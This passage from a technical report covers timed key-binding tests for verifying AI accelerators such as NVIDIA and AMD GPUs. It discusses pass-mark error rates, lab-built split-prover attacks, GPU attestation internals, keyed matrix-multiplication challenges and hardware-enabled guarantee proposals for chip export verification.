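In the earlier example with half-microsecond steps, a genuine chip took 0.5 seconds and a split prover took at least 3 seconds, however fast its device B was. A pass mark of 1 second would result in almost no errors. Choosing a pass mark becomes harder when the steps are longer or the two devices are closer together.

Suppose a challenge has 2,000 steps of 250 microseconds, so a genuine chip takes 500 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1 millisecond. A split with a 3-microsecond round trip per step adds 6 milliseconds. If both sets of times are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the error rates are as follows.

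| Pass mark | Genuine chip fails | Split prover passes | False alarms among 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 502 ms | 2.3% | 0.003% | 228 |
| 503 ms | 0.13% | 0.13% | 13 |
| 504 ms | 0.003% | 2.3% | 0.3 |
| 503 ms, average of four runs | One in a billion | One in a billion | 0.00001 |

With the pass mark at 503 milliseconds, testing each chip once in a fleet of 10,000 would give a regulator 13 false alarms per round, which would be a nuisance. If 10 of the chips were really split, more than half of the alarms would be false. Averaging four runs halves the standard deviation, which puts the pass mark six standard deviations from both averages.

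The verifier can also retest a chip that fails and raise an alarm only if it fails again. It can then expect one false alarm in about 55 rounds, but a split prover gets two chances to pass, which doubles its success rate to 0.27%. The verifier must limit the number of attempts and count a missing answer as a failure. Otherwise, the owner of a split prover could discard every late answer, blame the network and try again, with about an even chance of passing within 500 attempts.

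Real measurements don't fit a normal distribution exactly. The altered version of SAGE's checksum averaged only 1.3 milliseconds above the pass mark. If its times had varied as much as the honest ones, about 7% of altered runs should have passed, but the fastest that Ivanov and colleagues report was just above the mark. In the results that Kovah and colleagues published for five of their computers, 8 of 948 honest measurements fell outside the computer's own limits, about three times as many as a normal distribution predicts. When they judged computers by limits taken from another machine, as many as 9 of 190 measurements fell outside. No computer had more than two such results in a row, so raising an alarm only after three in a row would have avoided every false alarm.

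Repeating the challenge does not correct for a lasting difference in speed between chips. Li and colleagues cite a study of a million consumer PCs in which 1% ran more than 0.5% above or below their rated clock speed. In the example above, a genuine chip that was 1% slow would take 505 milliseconds and fail almost every time. A chip that was 1% fast would take 495 milliseconds, and a split prover built from equally fast hardware would take 501 milliseconds and usually pass.

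The verifier can reduce these errors by giving each chip its own baseline speed. The manufacturer should measure this speed before sale, because an owner who controlled the measurement could make the chip look slow and gain time to cheat later. Temperature and age may also change the speed, so the manufacturer needs to test chips under a range of conditions.

No pass mark can compensate for steps that are too long. In this example, if device B were just over 1.2% faster than the genuine chip, its speed would offset the whole 6-millisecond delay. Averaging more runs would not help, because the two arrangements would take the same time.

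### Building a split prover in the laboratory

The most direct way to judge a key-binding design is to build the attack it is meant to stop. An acceptance test could run as follows.

1. **Separate the devices.** Engineers connect a genuine root of trust to the fastest accelerator they can get, over the shortest practical link. They optimise the software and try to hide the delay by working ahead or running parallel chains.
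2. **Test the equipment.** They first try the split prover on a compute-then-sign challenge, which it should pass. If it fails, the equipment is too slow to reveal anything about the new design.
3. **Confirm the answers.** The split prover must return correct keyed answers. A wrong answer shows only that the attack has a fault.
4. **Measure both arrangements.** They time many genuine chips and the split prover at several distances, temperatures and workloads. They use one set of honest runs to choose the pass mark and another to test it.
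5. **Remove the computing time.** The laboratory can record all the intermediate values in advance and have device B return them immediately, as Li and colleagues did with their helper. Device B still has to call the root of trust at each step, so the remaining time is close to the least that any faster accelerator could achieve over that link.

The fifth step is useful because nobody can be sure they have built the best attack. Li and colleagues' working attack took 43.72 microseconds per exchange, while their theoretical minimum was about 2.5. If they had set the pass mark at 23 microseconds, about halfway between the honest time and the attack they built, a better engineer could have beaten it easily. The designer should therefore keep the pass mark close to the honest times and compare it with the theoretical minimum as well as the measured attack.

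The number of runs limits how low a pass or failure rate the test can establish. If no split prover passes in *N* independent runs, the true pass rate is below about 3/*N* with 95% confidence. Showing that split provers pass fewer than one attempt in 1,000 therefore takes 3,000 runs without a pass, or 25 minutes at half a second each. Showing that fewer than one honest run in 100,000 fails takes 300,000 runs without a failure. A hundred chips could finish those in another 25 minutes, but the result would be weak evidence about chips from other production batches.

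Outside testers may find attacks the designers missed. Kovah and colleagues had an external group attack their checksum, and one tester independently found a simple way for malware to take back control as soon as the check finished. They changed the checksum to cover the return addresses the attack relied on. They planned to publish their own attacks along with the code, including the less effective ones, so that other researchers could improve them.

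## Fit the scheme to a real AI accelerator

Current data-centre GPUs already contain an identity key that their owners cannot read. The key is in a small security processor that signs reports about the GPU's firmware but does none of the GPU's calculations. A key-binding test would have to call that processor at every step or run on a GPU whose arithmetic units have their own key.

### The identity key in NVIDIA's GPUs

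NVIDIA sells its current generation, Vera Rubin, in racks of 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera processors. The most detailed public account of the identity key covers the H100, which is two generations older. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out the H100's security system from patents, NVIDIA's open-source driver code and messages they intercepted between the driver and the GPU.

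NVIDIA burns a unique secret into fuses on each chip during manufacture. According to Gu and colleagues, only one of the GPU's built-in processors, SEC2, can read it. The GPU combines this secret with hashes of its firmware to derive an attestation key, which signs attestation reports. The chip's identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, so a verifier can trace every report to one chip.

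It is unclear which processor produces the signature. In NVIDIA's patents it is SEC2, but in a 2023 talk NVIDIA engineers said it was a different security processor. Gu and colleagues point out that this makes no difference to security because NVIDIA trusts both. It could matter for a timed test, since the two may differ in speed.

Because the key is on the same die as the arithmetic units, an owner cannot ship the accelerators abroad and keep the keys at home. Device A in a split prover therefore has to be a whole GPU, though it could be a broken one. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs in which about 0.45% needed replacing each year. At that rate, a fleet of 2,000 would discard about nine GPUs a year, and one with failed memory might still be able to sign.

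The cheaper split would become possible again if a location scheme used a key outside the GPU. Avellar and Grunewald suggest storing the keys for location checks in a TPM "or similar solution". If that were a separate chip, an owner might be able to remove it.

### What an attestation report covers

A user's post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, describes how software requests a report. Gu and colleagues describe the checks that follow.

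1. The verifier picks a nonce, and software on the server asks NVIDIA's driver for a report.
2. The driver passes the request to the GPU's control processor through SPDM, an industry protocol that devices use to identify themselves.
3. The GPU returns a signed report with 64 records, each containing a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware.
4. The verifier checks five certificates, from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root, and asks an NVIDIA service whether any have been revoked.
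5. The verifier compares the hashes with reference values from NVIDIA.

NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the same procedure for a single Blackwell GPU. With Vera Rubin, the verifier may want to check a whole rack. A talk at the CC Summit (2026) described it as a new challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what a successful check establishes, including the GPU's model and unique identifier, its firmware and driver versions, whether debugging is on, and whether the nonce matches. It does not include the program that ran, its result or its speed. The report also omits some of the server's software. The forum user loaded a modified version of the driver's kernel module and the check still passed, because the GPU measures only its own fuses and firmware.

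Neither NVIDIA nor AMD gives a signing time in its attestation documents, and their customers have little need for fast signing. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, and its Fleet Intelligence service repeats the check daily or on demand. A signature probably takes milliseconds or longer on a small security processor. Reaching the processor also takes time. Gu and colleagues timed data transfers between the server and the H100's control processor, and found that for 8 to 256 bytes, the fixed overhead of the request affected the transfer time much more than the amount of data did.

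AMD's newest accelerator, the MI455X, went on sale in July 2026. Its white paper describes a root of trust on the chip, support for SPDM and a protected execution mode, but does not identify the processor that uses the identity key. For the earlier MI350 series, AMD names DICE, a standard method that derives a device's keys from a secret in the chip and a hash of its firmware. NVIDIA's method is similar, so a key-binding scheme would probably face the same obstacles on both companies' chips.

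### Confidential computing on a GPU

Confidential computing extends the protection of an enclave to a GPU. A customer's program runs in a confidential virtual machine, which the server's processor protects from the server's owner. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on session keys and encrypt everything that passes between them.

In this mode, the H100 also blocks the server from accessing most of its control registers. Gu and colleagues read all 4.2 million register positions and got a non-zero value from only 1,042. The arithmetic units can work on data in a protected region of the GPU's memory but cannot access anything outside it. Separate circuits called copy engines move data in and out, encrypting and decrypting it on the way.

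The mode protects a customer from the server's owner. When a regulator suspects the owner, however, the owner can also act as the customer and run any program in the virtual machine. The regulator would therefore have to supply the virtual machine, which makes the test a form of attested execution.

The GPU's report does not identify the program, so the regulator has to rely on the server processor's attestation for that. An owner with a leaked attestation key for the server processor could imitate the regulator's virtual machine, exchange keys with a genuine GPU and do the computing elsewhere. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the GPU's own protection covers basic physical attacks, such as reading the connection between processor and GPU, but not sophisticated ones.

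### Speed or secrecy

The arithmetic units could use a key within nanoseconds if it were in their registers or memory. But they run whatever program the owner loads, and that program could copy the key to another machine. The security processor hides the key, but it may take milliseconds to answer each request from the arithmetic units.

Normal variation in the timing of such slow calls would hide a 3-microsecond round trip. The chip would also spend most of the test waiting, so the test would be poor evidence of computing power.

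Some ordinary processors already compute quickly with a key that is hidden from programs. Arm added pointer authentication to its processor designs in 2016 to stop attackers from altering pointers, the memory addresses that programs store. One instruction computes a short MAC for a pointer and puts it in the pointer's unused bits, and another checks the MAC before the program uses the pointer. The key sits in a special register that ordinary programs can use but not read. A related instruction computes a 32-bit MAC for any two 64-bit numbers. These instructions take only a few clock cycles.

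Intel introduced Key Locker in 2020. A program gives the processor an encryption key and receives a handle, which is an encrypted copy of the key. The program then deletes the original and passes the handle to special instructions whenever it needs to encrypt something. The handle works only on the processor that made it, so a thief cannot use a copy on another computer.

Both features rely on a trusted operating system, but the owner of an AI server controls the operating system. On Arm, the operating system can read and replace the pointer keys. With Key Locker, the program starts with the original key, and the operating system sets up the secret that protects the handles. A key-binding circuit would have to receive its key directly from the root of trust, by a path that no software on the server can read.

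An attacker can also try to guess the MACs because they are short. In 2022, MIT researchers showed with the PACMAN attack that a program on Apple's M1 could test guesses without causing a crash. Any permitted program can also use both features, including one that relays requests for a split prover.

### Four ways to use the key

The scheme could run on unchanged hardware, because an owner's software can already request an attestation report with a nonce of its choice. A test could link these signed reports into a chain by using a hash of each intermediate result as the nonce and the report's signature to choose the next input.

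Suppose a report takes 50 milliseconds and the GPU computes for 10 milliseconds between reports. A hundred steps would take a genuine GPU 6 seconds. A split prover with a 30-millisecond round trip would need 9 seconds, or 8 if device B were infinitely fast. The test could detect a split between distant countries even though signing is slow, as long as the signing time is consistent. A split between neighbouring servers would add only 0.3 milliseconds to the whole test.

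The copy engines already encrypt data with keys that the arithmetic units do not need, but the driver in the virtual machine also has those keys. New firmware might instead load a short-lived key agreed between the verifier and the root of trust, although NVIDIA publishes too little about these circuits to confirm that this is possible.

The designer would also have to make the test use the encryption's authentication tag to choose the next input. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that NVIDIA uses AES-GCM, which encrypts data by combining it with a stream of secret bits. That stream depends on the key and a message counter, but not on the data, so device A could send the whole stream to device B in one batch. AES-GCM also produces a 16-byte authentication tag, which does depend on the data.

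**Locked firmware that runs the whole test.** The GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. NVIDIA could add a test that stops the owner's programs, closes the GPU's outside connections, computes the answer and signs it. The arithmetic units could safely hold a key during the test if the firmware erased the key before the owner's programs restarted. This would defeat a split at any distance, and it would not require precise timing.

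The verifier would have to trust firmware that only NVIDIA can inspect. Census Labs' *Challenging the Boundaries of CC* reports an outside test of attestation on H100s in Google's cloud. The basic checks worked as expected, but outsiders could not verify the firmware at the root of the system, and the signing process concentrated trust in the vendors.

A chip maker could build a small keyed circuit into new chips, beside the arithmetic units or the memory controller. The circuit would answer in well under a microsecond and never reveal its key. An update could not add this circuit to chips already in use.

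| Option | What has to change | Split it could detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chained reports | The verifier's software | Between distant countries | Signing times are unpublished |
| Short-lived key in the copy engines | The maker's firmware | Possibly between nearby buildings | Any program can request a tag |
| Locked test | The maker's firmware | At any distance, if the protection holds | The verifier has to trust closed firmware |
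| Keyed circuit | The chip itself | Between neighbouring servers, or closer | It excludes existing chips |

### A matrix test with keyed blocks

A keyed circuit could choose which blocks of numbers the chip multiplies next, though no current chip has one. The following sketch uses AMD's published figures for the MI455X because they give the speeds of its memory and arithmetic units in detail.

The MI455X has 256 work group processors, which are clusters of arithmetic units. AMD gives a top clock speed of 2.4 gigahertz and a peak of 40.3 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second. The chip has 432 gigabytes of memory and can read it at 23.3 terabytes per second. In the sketch, each work group processor has its own keyed circuit and runs one chain.

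1. The chip fills 400 gigabytes of memory with pseudorandom 4-bit numbers derived from the nonce. They form 12.2 million blocks of 256 × 256 numbers, and each block takes up 32 kilobytes.
2. Each work group processor starts with a different 32-byte value *x*.
3. The keyed circuit computes F(*x*), which selects two blocks.
4. The work group processor reads the two blocks and multiplies them.
5. It mixes all 65,536 numbers in the product into *x* to get the next value.
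6. After 100,000 steps, the chip combines the 256 final values, and the root of trust signs the result.

The next table estimates how long a step takes. The first two times are assumptions, and the others follow from AMD's figures if mixing in each number takes three operations.

| Part of a step | Microseconds |
|---|---|
| Keyed call | 0.1 |
| Waiting for the first data from memory | 0.5 |
| Reading two blocks | 0.7 |
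| Multiplying them | 0.2 |
| Mixing the product into *x* | 0.6 |
| **Total** | **2.1** |

A genuine chip would therefore finish in 0.21 seconds. An equally fast split prover with a 3-microsecond round trip would take 0.51 seconds, or 0.31 seconds if device B were infinitely fast. A time limit of 0.25 seconds would reject both. With a 30-millisecond round trip, the split prover would take 50 minutes.

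The chip would make 25.6 million keyed calls, or about 122 million per second. If each call takes in 32 bytes and returns 32, a split prover has to send about 3.9 gigabytes per second in each direction. That is 4% of the capacity of an 800-gigabit network port, so the test depends entirely on the delay.

A neighbouring GPU on a fast direct link is harder to detect. If the round trip were 1 microsecond, an equally fast device B would take 0.31 seconds and fail, but a device twice as fast would match the genuine chip's time.

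#### Shortcuts in the arithmetic

The mixing in step 5 has to be nonlinear. If the chip just added up all the numbers in the product, a cheater could get the same total without multiplying the blocks. They could add up each column of the first block and each row of the second, multiply the matching totals, and add the results, which takes 256 multiplications instead of 16.8 million.

Every genuine chip also has to produce exactly the same bits. Ordinary AI arithmetic rounds its results, and the rounding can depend on the order of the additions. The 4-bit numbers in this test are small enough for a 32-bit total to hold every sum exactly, provided the numbers share one scale factor and the hardware keeps all the bits.

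As in a keyed memory checksum, recreating a block also has to be slower than reading it.

#### What remains untested

The matrix units would be busy for only about 10% of the test, and the memory would run at about a third of its top speed. Larger blocks would keep the matrix units busier but weaken the timing check. Blocks of 1,024 × 1,024 take at least 14 microseconds to multiply, so device B could make up for a 3-microsecond round trip even if it were less than 30% faster.

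The chip would read about 98.5% of the blocks in the filled memory on average. But the test does not use other number formats or the 36 links that join the chip to other GPUs. It also lasts a fifth of a second, which is too short to show whether the cooling could support hours of work.

The main drawback for the owner is the interruption. AMD gives a peak rate of 256 gigabytes per second for the link between the GPU and the server's processor, or 128 in each direction. Moving 432 gigabytes of the owner's data out of the GPU would therefore take at least 3.4 seconds, and moving it back would take as long again. The verifier could reduce the disruption by testing between jobs or filling only part of the memory, though a partial test would provide less evidence about the rest of the memory.

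### Why the keyed circuit must refuse outside requests

The times above assume that the owner's software can send any value to the keyed circuit and read the reply. A program on device A could therefore relay requests from device B, which could pass the challenge if it were nearby and fast enough.

Taking F's input only from the matrix units and sending its output only to the memory controller would close this direct route, but the owner might still find an indirect one. Multiplying any block by the identity matrix returns the same block, so a program that chooses what to multiply can pass a value of its choice through the matrix units to F. It could then work out F(*x*) by checking which blocks the memory controller fetched.

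The hardware therefore has to control the whole step. It should choose both blocks, run the full multiplication, mix the product into *x* and hide the intermediate values until the end. It should start only when it receives a challenge signed by the verifier, and stop after the agreed number of steps. An owner could not use such a circuit to answer for another device, even over a very short connection. The circuit would be a small enclave for a single program, and its security would depend on the maker having closed every other path.

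An open circuit is simpler and lets verifiers change the test later. A designer who expects only long-distance splits could accept that.

### Proposals for AI hardware

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) are the closest proposals to a complete protected test. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with an auxiliary "guarantee processor". All of the chip's communication would pass through this processor. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would wipe its secret keys and could permanently disable the AI chip by blowing fuses.

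The guarantee processor could help with key binding by blocking outside messages during a challenge, which would cut device A off from device B. It could also time the challenge, since *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists a reliable clock as a requirement.

The weak point is that the key and the arithmetic would be in separate chips. An owner who opened the enclosure without triggering the alarm could connect the guarantee processor to a different accelerator a few centimetres away. Signals cross that distance in less than a nanosecond, so no timing test would detect the change.

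*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a location-checking device of this kind would take one or two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and fit to existing chips. That is faster than designing a new accelerator. However, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that nobody has tested anti-tamper methods extensively on high-performance AI chips. These chips produce much more heat than ordinary ones, so an enclosure has to release the heat without giving an attacker access to the chip.

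Privacy is another concern, because the guarantee processor could read everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests publishing the processor's design and comparing it with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. That would help owners check for hidden functions, but they would still have to trust any unscanned chips. A matrix test reveals much less, since it works on random numbers and returns one signed value.

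Simpler proposals check only location. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that ping-based checks would cost less than $1 million for firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for servers. They report a rudimentary prototype on H100s, and warn that an owner could use faster connections to make a chip appear to be elsewhere. Neither this method nor key binding can track a chip until somebody installs it and connects it to a network.

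They also describe how physical inspections can fail. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants shipped the real servers to China and then showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers. An ordinary attestation request would have exposed the replicas, because they had no genuine keys. Key binding would have been needed only if the replicas had contained working keys.

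Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking chips in real time is not feasible at scale, and that a location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. This objection also applies to key binding, because passing the matrix test shows that a GPU can multiply matrices with its own key, but not who uses it for the rest of the day.
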